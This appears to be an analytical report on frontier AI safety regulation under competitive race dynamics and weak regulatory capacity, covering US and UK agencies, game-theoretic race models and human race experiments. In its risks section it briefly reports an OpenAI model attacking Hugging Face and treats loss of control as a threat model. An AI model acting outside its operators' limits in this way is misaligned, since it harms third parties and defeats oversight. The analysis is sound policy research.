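# Strict safety requirements for frontier AI developers when rivals race and regulators lack capacity

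## The problem: few developers, close competition and unfinished regulators

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, agreements and company policies that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Few companies do this, because it takes more computing hardware, money and specialist staff than most organizations can gather. A safety requirement is a duty to do, show or avoid something to reduce severe risk. Lawmakers can impose it, several parties can agree on it, or a company can adopt it alone.

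Two conditions make strict requirements hard to introduce. The developers compete closely, and the effect of that competition on how much care each one takes is called race dynamics. The public bodies that might supervise them also lack regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, access, money and legal powers to check and enforce requirements.

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers by any definition, and Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI usually count too. The US government has dealt with much the same group. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records agreements for government testing before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, according to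 the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Chinese companies such as Z.ai follow behind, often with open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The group has no sharp boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by capability rather than a fixed amount of computing power, and treats its boundary as shifting with the technology.

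### The risks

One severe risk that recurs in the proposals is that a model helps someone without training design or make a biological or chemical weapon. Another is cyberattack. In October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A third is loss of control, in which a system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. OpenAI disclosed such a case in July, when one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

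The fourth risk is automated AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. One danger is that capabilities could pass the level the developer planned for before anyone has built matching precautions. Much of this research also happens inside the company, so a rule that applies only from public release would come too late.

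The World Internet Conference finds many real incidents of fraud and cyberattack, but its evidence on catastrophic risks, including loss of control, comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgment. Lawmakers therefore have to write some requirements before there is a record of the harm they are meant to prevent. The US state bills that CSIS compared all cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most cover loss of control. Their thresholds for "catastrophic" harm are more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. CSIS does not list automated AI research as a separate risk category.

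### The 2023 proposal

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. The paper gives three reasons why frontier models need their own rules. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use. Models also spread, through theft or open release, to people who could not have built them.

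From this they derived three building blocks. Governments would need a process for setting and updating safety standards; visibility into development, through registration, reporting and whistleblower protection; and a way to make developers comply. The options for compliance ranged from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations, to requiring a license to deploy or even develop a frontier model. They thought self-regulation was a useful start but unlikely to protect the public sufficiently by itself.

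Some of the two dozen authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in their summary of the paper, called suspicion of bias toward company interests "healthy". They also left open whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time, and how to keep a regulator from falling under the influence of the firms it supervises. OpenAI openly advocated licenses in 2023. But the heaviest state proposals that followed failed, and the ones that passed mostly matched what companies already did, according to CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026.

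### Four kinds of requirement

Safety requirements differ in what they ask of the developer, and just as much in what they ask of whoever enforces them.

| Kind | Plain example | What the enforcer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish the company's safety framework, the document that sets out its main risks and precautions | Read it, and notice what is false or missing |
| Follow a process | Test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release | Check that the tests took place and that competent people ran them |
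| Meet an outcome | Release no model that gives an untrained person workable help in making a biological weapon | Measure the result independently of the developer |
| Obtain permission | Release a model only after a public authority has licensed it | Judge the evidence before release, at speed, and defend a refusal |

The table lists the requirements roughly in order of difficulty for the regulator, but that order is a less reliable guide to how strict they are. A disclosure duty with heavy penalties for false statements may constrain a company more than an outcome rule that nobody can measure.

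Existing rules mostly require procedures rather than outcomes. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and industry commitments, and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's risks, and take measures against those risks. The last duty comes closest to requiring an outcome, but the developer generally decides whether and when a measure is needed. Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California and New York leave it optional.

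A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model's developer faces stricter duties. For example, stricter duties might start when tests show that a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filtering dangerous requests, protecting the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run it), or monitoring its actions.

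A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a developer wants to release a model that has crossed the weapons threshold, it would claim that release adds no unacceptable risk of a biological attack. It would then break that claim into parts: the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, outsiders cannot steal the weights, and staff can spot and cut off a user who gets through. Each part needs evidence, such as the results of experts who spent weeks trying to defeat the filters. A reviewer looks for the weakest part. Unlike a list of tests, a safety case requires the developer to show that the system is acceptably safe, and failing to find a danger is not enough.

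### The cost of being strict alone

If one developer holds a finished model back for ten weeks of extra testing and its rivals do not, that developer bears the resulting losses alone. It loses sales during those weeks, and perhaps some customers permanently. Its researchers may prefer to work where their models get released. Lower revenue also leaves less money for the computing power its next model needs.

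Safety testing mostly benefits people other than the developer that pays for it. A catastrophe would harm many people who never bought anything from the developer, so the firm captures only a small share of the value of preventing one. Economists call this an externality, and Anderljung and colleagues give it as a reason for regulation. The benefit also shrinks if a rival releases a similar model without testing it, because the public then still faces most of the danger that the first firm's testing was meant to prevent.

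Firms still take some care, because an accident brings lawsuits and drives away customers, and some buyers will pay for a reputation for reliability. But a firm's own interests call for less care than would be best for the public, and close competition widens the gap.

A common safety requirement delays every developer equally, but only if it covers all the serious competitors and somebody enforces it. If everyone accepts a rule and no one checks compliance, careful firms are arguably worse off than with no rule, because they comply while others gain ground. Competition therefore makes regulatory capacity more valuable. Governments face similar pressure, since a national rule binds domestic companies but may not bind foreign ones. The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents AI as a race that the US intends to win.

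### Three gaps in regulatory capacity

Public bodies can lack expertise and staff, access to information, or legal power to act. These gaps need different remedies, and money alone solves only part of the problem.

**Expertise and staff.** The main federal body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST asked for $16 million on top of an $11 million base for fiscal 2027, partly to fund 34 new positions, most of them technical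 jobs paying about $144,000 or $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry. A sponsor of the bill to establish the center in law said the center needs close to $100 million a year.

NIST's target for fiscal 2027 was four evaluation reports on frontier models, or eight with the increase. Four would be less than one report for each of the companies named above.

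The British counterpart is larger. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion in public computing resources. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million and set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

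The size of the gap depends on what one counts. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, put AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at almost six times, after counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan as CAISI funding. The quality of CAISI's staff is less of a worry than their number, since Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed one director four days into his tenure in April, his replacement resigned within months, and the center still had no permanent head in November.

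Hiring from industry narrows this gap but risks giving developers influence over those who oversee them, a problem that Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open. The people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked for frontier developers. AISI's chief technology officer, for example, once led OpenAI's governance team.

Even a skilled tester can assess only what the developer lets it see. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's access to American companies' models as based on voluntary agreements. AISI also depends on collaboration with developers, but has achieved more with it. Transformer found that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. Private evaluators are in no stronger position,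 since the companies can limit their access or do without them.

Part of the difficulty is technical. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. But an agent may make a serious mistake along the way, and testers need the full record of its steps to find it.

The public sees even less. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026. NIST still issues guidance in the center's name, including a draft on evaluation practices open for comment until February 2027, so the restriction concerns findings about particular models.

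No one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed CAISI, as Transformer observed in July. The center can evaluate models, draft guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, but NIST lists no power to demand documents, delay a release or impose a fine. AISI also has no direct regulatory powers, although it has more influence within its own government. CAISI's position is also insecure because Congress has not written its duties into law. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could influence its findings.

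Other bodies do have legal powers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its provider. In California, developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York has assigned oversight to a new office within its Department of Financial Services. The main technical testers in the United States therefore work for the federal government, while the officials who can enforce a frontier AI statute work for the states.

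The same pattern appears more widely in the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, which used public information up to August 2026. More than half had relatively stable laws, policies and ethical rules, but only seven had comparably stable resources and capacity to carry them out. Six had stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and about a fifth had them for controlling how models are deployed. These are qualitative ratings of published arrangements, so they are probably too high for countries that publish more than they carry out.

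Anyone drafting a strict requirement under these conditions must specify it clearly enough that a developer knows what to do or prove and an outsider can tell whether it has done so. The drafter must also decide which duties begin at once, which wait for a capability threshold or for better-equipped regulators, and whether any should depend on what rivals do. Finally, the drafter must decide how to enforce the requirement, including who may stop a developer that has not complied.

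## Formal models: when racing developers cut safety and what changes their choice

How much a developer gains by skimping on safety affects how heavy a penalty must be and whether a duty can depend on what rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out that gain. The modeller names the players, lists what each can do, assigns a value to every outcome, and then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The models discussed here use assumed numbers rather than data about real developers, so they can show which conditions make carelessness advantageous, but not how often those conditions hold.

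### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

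Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that dropping precautions rarely changes the winner.

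In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety level s slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e, where e is enmity, because it replaces a rival's successful project with the team's own. The cut also adds expected harm in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the added expected harm, at s = µ/(en), or take full precautions if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or enmity increases. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it expects less harm from its own recklessness.

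Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at its maximum and µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks, and the danger is that one of them wins. If every team's capability is public, the danger comes from a close race, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows.

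More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes a weak winner less likely. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 1.3% to 0.5%. Armstrong and colleagues still thought encouraging groups to merge was generally the most useful way to influence the number of teams. They also suggested building trust and steering research toward methods where cutting corners gains little.

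### What rivals know about each other

The finding that information raises risk depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. This matters for policy because the finding seems to count against disclosure duties, which are among the easiest for a weak regulator to impose. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption and gives each side a probability of winning. It models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and a quantity called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. When decisiveness is very high, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

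When both sides' capabilities are published, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little to gain from a gamble, but rivals who learn that they are close cut precautions to get ahead. The second effect is larger in a highly decisive race with strong enmity, so publishing capabilities adds to the risk. When the race is less decisive, publishing them is safer than keeping them secret. In one set of simulations, the switch came at a decisiveness of 6, which has no obvious counterpart in a real industry.

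Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed them, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik illustrates the opposite problem. A close rival's public demonstration led the US government to speed up a satellite program it had not treated as urgent. These cases help explain the mechanism but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

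In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back a risky technology unless it catches up, while a capable laggard facing a bitter rival cuts corners. Human players also tended to take more risks when behind in the experiment reported in Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

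These formal models concern information about capability, so it matters what a safety rule makes developers disclose. A report on whether a developer protected its model weights or completed its tests mainly reveals how careful it is, so it gives rivals much less reason to speed up. Capability test results reveal both how careful the developer is and how capable its AI is. A regulator worried about a close race could therefore receive the capability results in confidence and publish the findings about precautions.

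### When regulation helps and when it does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a regulator should intervene at all. In its model, developers need a fixed number of steps to reach a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, s, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so developers tend to copy whichever approach has earned more rather than calculate the best choice.

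Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability p. When the prize is near and far exceeds any earnings along the way, the pair does better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, but safety spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The second threshold is much higher because a developer must earn more by being safe, on average, against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals, and a safe developer loses the prize whenever its rival is unsafe.

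If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers adopt safe practices without a regulator. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely but tend to end up working unsafely, so a rule that changes their behavior benefits them too. Below 33%, they earn more on average by taking the risk, because the delay from working safely would lose them more than they would gain by avoiding setbacks. This is the case in which Han and colleagues conclude that regulation does harm.

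That conclusion depends on whose losses count. Welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race. The results still hold when a setback also hurts the other developers. But if outsiders lose nine times as much whenever a careless developer loses its winnings, the 33% threshold falls to about 3.3%. For biological weapons or loss of control, where most of the victims would be outsiders, a race that looks low-risk to the developers could easily need regulation. The warning is more persuasive for ordinary product failures, which mainly hurt the company and its customers.

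Adding competitors widens the range of conditions in which regulation helps, because a larger field is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins. When the prize is distant, developers' earnings come mainly from each step, so safe practices spread more easily and the chance of being caught matters more than speed. In some of these cases developers are more cautious than is good for their joint earnings, and the paper recommends less monitoring.

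### A worked example

A small example shows how the level of risk affects the kind of rule that can work. Its numbers do not describe any real developer.

Two labs compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful or both are careless, each wins half the time. If only one is careless, it wins 80% of the time. Each careless lab has an independent probability p of causing a disaster that reduces both labs' payoffs to zero. The table gives one lab's expected payoff.

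| Value of p | Both careful | Only this lab careless | Only the rival careless | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 72 | 18 | 40.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 24 | 6 | 4.5 |

A lab whose rival is careful gets 50 by being careful and 80(1 − p) by being careless, so it does better by being careless if p is below 0.375. If the rival is careless, the lab gets 20(1 − p) by being careful and 50(1 − p)² by being careless, so it does better by being careless if p is below 0.6.

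Below 0.375, carelessness is the dominant choice, meaning that each lab does better by being careless whatever its rival does. Both labs end up careless even though both would prefer mutual care. Above 0.6, care is dominant, and neither lab needs a rule to protect its own interests. Between 0.375 and 0.6, each lab does best by matching the other, so mutual care and mutual carelessness are both stable outcomes.

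In this middle range, a conditional pledge can be enough. If each lab promises to be careful as long as the other is, neither gains by breaking the promise, and no one has to impose a fine. But the labs need some confidence in each other. At p = 0.5, being careful is the better choice if a lab thinks its rival is at least 20% likely to be careful. At p = 0.4, the threshold rises to 75%.

The same pledge fails in the low range. At p = 0.1, a lab that breaks its promise while its rival keeps its own gets 72 instead of 50, a gain of 22. Against a careless rival, the gain from carelessness is 22.5, so an expected penalty of 22.5 is enough in either case. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, so a regulator that catches 90% of breaches needs a fine of 25, while one that catches 30% needs a fine of 75.

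Larger fines can therefore make up for weak detection, but only to a point. A fine of 75 is more than a lone careless lab expects to earn. If the law capped fines at 50, the regulator would have to catch at least 45% of breaches. The penalty also has to apply to careless conduct whether or not it causes harm, because a company held liable only after a disaster may have no money left to pay.

Enforcement and conditional pledges can also work together. At p = 0.3, a lab gains 6 by being careless against a careful rival and 10.5 against a careless one. An expected penalty of 10.5 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty just over 6 makes mutual care stable, and a conditional pledge can then get both labs to choose it. A regulator that lacks the capacity to secure care through penalties alone could therefore still support an agreement. At p = 0.1 the two figures are 22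 and 22.5, so a pledge barely reduces the penalty needed.

A regulator needs the highest penalty when the labs themselves face the least risk. A lab that expects little harm to itself from carelessness has the most to gain from speed, even if outsiders face severe danger.

### Why conditional promises need observable conduct

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise that applies only if rivals behave in a stated way, or if the developer has a clear lead. Anthropic has made some commitments of this kind. Such a promise protects a developer from being the only careful one, but the developer must find out what its rivals are doing. If a rival's breach stays hidden at p = 0.1, the careful lab gets 18 instead of the 40.5 it would have got by being careless too. A lab that expects hidden breaches therefore has little reason to promise anything. Mistaken suspicion is also harmful. At p =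 0.5, a false report that one lab has dropped its precautions could lead both labs to drop them, which would cut each lab's payoff from 50 to 12.5.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers can first agree to work safely. The agreement holds only if both accept. If a developer accepts and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can impose a sanction that slows it down, but a developer that declines faces no sanction. The important strategy is to work safely with a partner that has committed, punish cheating, and work unsafely with anyone who refuses to commit. Developers that follow it benefit from mutual safety without letting an uncommitted rival race ahead of them.

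In simulations, letting developers choose whether to promise safe work, and punishing those who broke the promise, produced safer behavior in the range where developers would otherwise work unsafely against their joint interest. It also avoided the over-regulation that blanket penalties caused when risk was low, because developers could openly opt out. The regulator did not have to know the level of risk in advance. However, the scheme depended on effective sanctions. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made the promise and broke it.

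An opt-out is harder to defend for catastrophic risks. Han and colleagues again measure welfare by developers' payoffs, which leaves out any harm to the public when a company declines to commit. A real developer could decline because the risk to its own business was small, and leave the public exposed. For severe risks, the binding promise and the penalty for breaking it are probably the more useful parts of the scheme.

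*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as research and institutions improve. When the more capable firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race, and the results resemble the three ranges in the worked example. Racing is the only such equilibrium when the disaster risk is low, racing and mutual restraint are both possible at intermediate risk, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high.

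They then let firms hide new capabilities until deployment. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. Knowledge about rivals helps here but can be dangerous in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, because in those models each team chooses its safety level only once. Information can then only make a team more or less willing to gamble. When firms can respond over time, they can also use information to reward restraint and respond to a breach. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected information to play this role where agreements are possible.

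A conditional commitment therefore requires evidence about what a rival does internally, such as which models it uses and what precautions it applies to them. By the time a rival releases a model publicly, it may already have gained its lead. Competitors are unlikely to open their systems to each other, but an outside body with access to several developers could provide this evidence, even if it has no power to punish.

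### Paying someone to look

Both the deterrence condition and conditional promises depend on someone detecting breaches. If public bodies lack the staff, governments could license private regulators to do part of this work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how governments should pay these private regulators.

A private regulator can inspect thoroughly or cheaply. Cheap inspection detects nothing, while thorough inspection costs 1 unit more and detects unsafe work 60% of the time in the main simulations. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to work safely. The relevant companies work safely under a thorough regulator and unsafely under a cheap one.

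Paying the regulator a bounty for each violation it finds fails because a thorough regulator deters violations, so it pays for inspections and collects no bounties. Regulators learn to save money on inspections, and companies go back to unsafe work. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government always pays the regulator but takes the money back if it discovers unsafe work that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2, the regulator's profits are as follows.

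| Payment scheme | Thorough regulator | Cheap regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each violation found | −1 | 0 |
| Payment kept unless the regulator misses unsafe work | 0.2 | 0 |

The payment must exceed the extra cost of thorough inspection, and by a wider margin if a cheap regulator sometimes detects violations by luck. Even then, some regulators in the simulations kept using cheap inspections and some companies remained unsafe. If companies are unsafe regardless of inspection, a thorough regulator loses money because it misses some of them and forfeits its payment. A larger payment would correct this, but would also encourage inspection where the risk in the model is too low to justify it.

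A government that uses private regulators still needs capacity of its own, because it can reclaim a payment only if it can discover for itself what the regulator missed, for example through incident investigations, whistleblowers or repeat inspections of a random sample. The model also matches companies with regulators, so it omits the possibility that a company seeks out a lenient one. A real scheme would have to prevent that, perhaps by having the government assign the regulator.

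### Relaxing the assumptions

The worked example simplifies the real industry by assuming that the labs compete for a single prize, know the size of the risk, have customers who do not care about safety, and learn nothing by waiting.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing models mostly concern winner-takes-all races. Real developers can share a market for years. If 60 of the 100 is split equally whatever happens and the labs compete only for the remaining 40, the three ranges remain but shift. Carelessness is then dominant only below p = 0.19, and care is dominant above 0.24. At p = 0.1, the expected penalty needed falls from 22.5 to 6.3, so a much weaker regulator would be enough.

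*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons labs race. They compete for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the paper's calculation, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a rule binding them all to the pace that suits them jointly. Removing the competition for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if that chance is 25%. These shares are smaller if the other force is removed first. The inputs come partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures describe that scenario and are not forecasts.

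**No customer demand for safety.** Suppose buyers prefer careful labs, so a lone careless lab wins 60% of the time instead of 80%. At p = 0.1, the penalty needed falls to 4.5. If buyers' preferences removed the careless lab's advantage completely, no penalty would be needed. Han and colleagues make a similar comparison with vaccines, whose makers earn nothing until they have shown the authorities that their product is safe.

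Buyers will only pay for qualities they notice and care about. A business customer may pay for a model that does not leak its data, but it has less reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the model to build a weapon. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider could invest too little because it did not receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so there is still a case for a binding rule, at least for harms to people other than customers.

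**Known risk.** Developers disagree about how dangerous their work is. If one lab puts p at 0.5 and the other at 0.3, the more optimistic lab is careless whatever the other does. The other lab expects this and does better to be careless too, so an exchange of conditional promises fails, even though it would have worked if both had put p at 0.5. Nobody can be sure which range a real race is in, so the clear boundary between cases that need a promise and cases that need enforcement cannot serve as a practical guide.

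The deterrence condition is more robust. A lab gains the most from carelessness, 30, when it sees no risk at all, so an expected penalty of 30 deters every lab in the example, whatever it believes. But the rule also restrains labs when the risk turns out to be negligible, which is the harm that Han and colleagues warn about. That harm would be small if the rule required a few extra weeks of testing, but could be large if it required a long halt.

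Delaying development may give researchers time to make later models safer. In Gan's model this is the main benefit of delay, because safety knowledge gained now also protects every later and more capable system. But if nobody learned anything and the danger came simply from having a capable model in use, slower development would only prolong exposure to that danger.

Safety research can also make a promise to be careful harder to sustain. Suppose research lowers the chance that a careless lab causes a disaster from p = 0.5 to p = 0.3. In the example, the labs could sustain mutual care at 0.5, with no chance of disaster, but at 0.3 each does better by being careless, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster rises to 51%. Economists call this risk compensation. Research that makes careful work faster avoids the problem because it reduces the advantage of carelessness. Fudenberg and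 Koh find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but in their model racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

A common rule still reduces risk more than one developer's restraint when the model includes learning. In Gan's calibration, when one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls by only part of what the rule would achieve. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, while leaving it free to race, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, whereas a common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research lowers it to about 4%. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement can reduce risk by increasing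 safety effort, but each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

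## Experiments: how people and AI models behave in simulated development races

Formal models assume that developers pursue their payoffs or copy whoever earned more. An experiment can check whether people behave that way, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and records every choice. Fernández Domingos and Han turned the race model of Han and colleagues into a game for paid online participants, and other researchers have since had language models play it. Role-playing exercises include governments and crises that the game leaves out, but they measure much less.

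### How the game worked

Each participant represented a company racing against one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

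The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Each round also paid a few points:

| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An unsafe move therefore earned 1.4 points (about 3 pence) more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, a company that had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen the unsafe move, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner that had been unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. A company that finished behind faced no setback, however often it had chosen the unsafe move.

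When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, and two who were always unsafe could expect about 7. But a single unsafe move in a nine-round race carried only a 10% risk, and against a rival that stayed safe throughout, it won the whole prize and was worth about 99 points on average. This gave each player a reason to be slightly less careful than the rival and hope that the rival did not respond.

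Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Players could see their rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions publicly, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

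The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose the unsafe option 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% of the time at 90% risk. The study could have missed a small effect, but the slight difference was in the direction opposite to the one predicted. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

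The first result is surprising because the stakes in the game were high. The researchers later built an evolutionary model to interpret their data. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the model and found that, at its main settings, it predicts that unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. The model came close to the human data only when its simulated players responded very weakly to their earnings.

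Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing the first results. Its members chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, and the gap from each of the other groups was just large enough to be statistically significant. However, the researchers ran the groups at different times, and the groups differed in makeup. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the researchers found that the gap was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore at most weak evidence that people became more careless when carelessness had little consequence for them.

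### Copying the rival

The data did not support the registered predictions, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such exploratory findings warrant more caution, because a search through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose unsafe after their rival did. The researchers used logistic regression, in which a positive coefficient means an unsafe choice becomes more likely. The table converts their coefficients into percentages for a player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time.

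| Circumstance | Analysis | Coefficient | Chance of choosing unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe last round | Simple | 0.86 | 70% |
| Rival was unsafe last round | Full | 0.61 | 65% |
| Rival was unsafe last round | Registered in advance | 0.28 | 57% |
| Player is one step further ahead | Full | −0.30 | 43% |

In the full analysis, the effect of each circumstance can depend on the others, so the figure for a rival's unsafe move applies to a player whose own last move was safe and whose position was average. The preregistered analysis also accounts for some pairs of players being more careless than others. In that analysis, the association with the rival's move is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger figures may therefore reflect pairs that were careless throughout, rather than one player reacting to the other.

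Still, the payoffs for each round probably don't explain the pattern, since an unsafe move earned the same extra 1.4 points whichever move the rival chose. Players may have been trying to keep up or retaliating. The experiment cannot separate these motives, and it did not assign rivals' moves at random. A computer-controlled rival with preset moves would allow a cleaner test.

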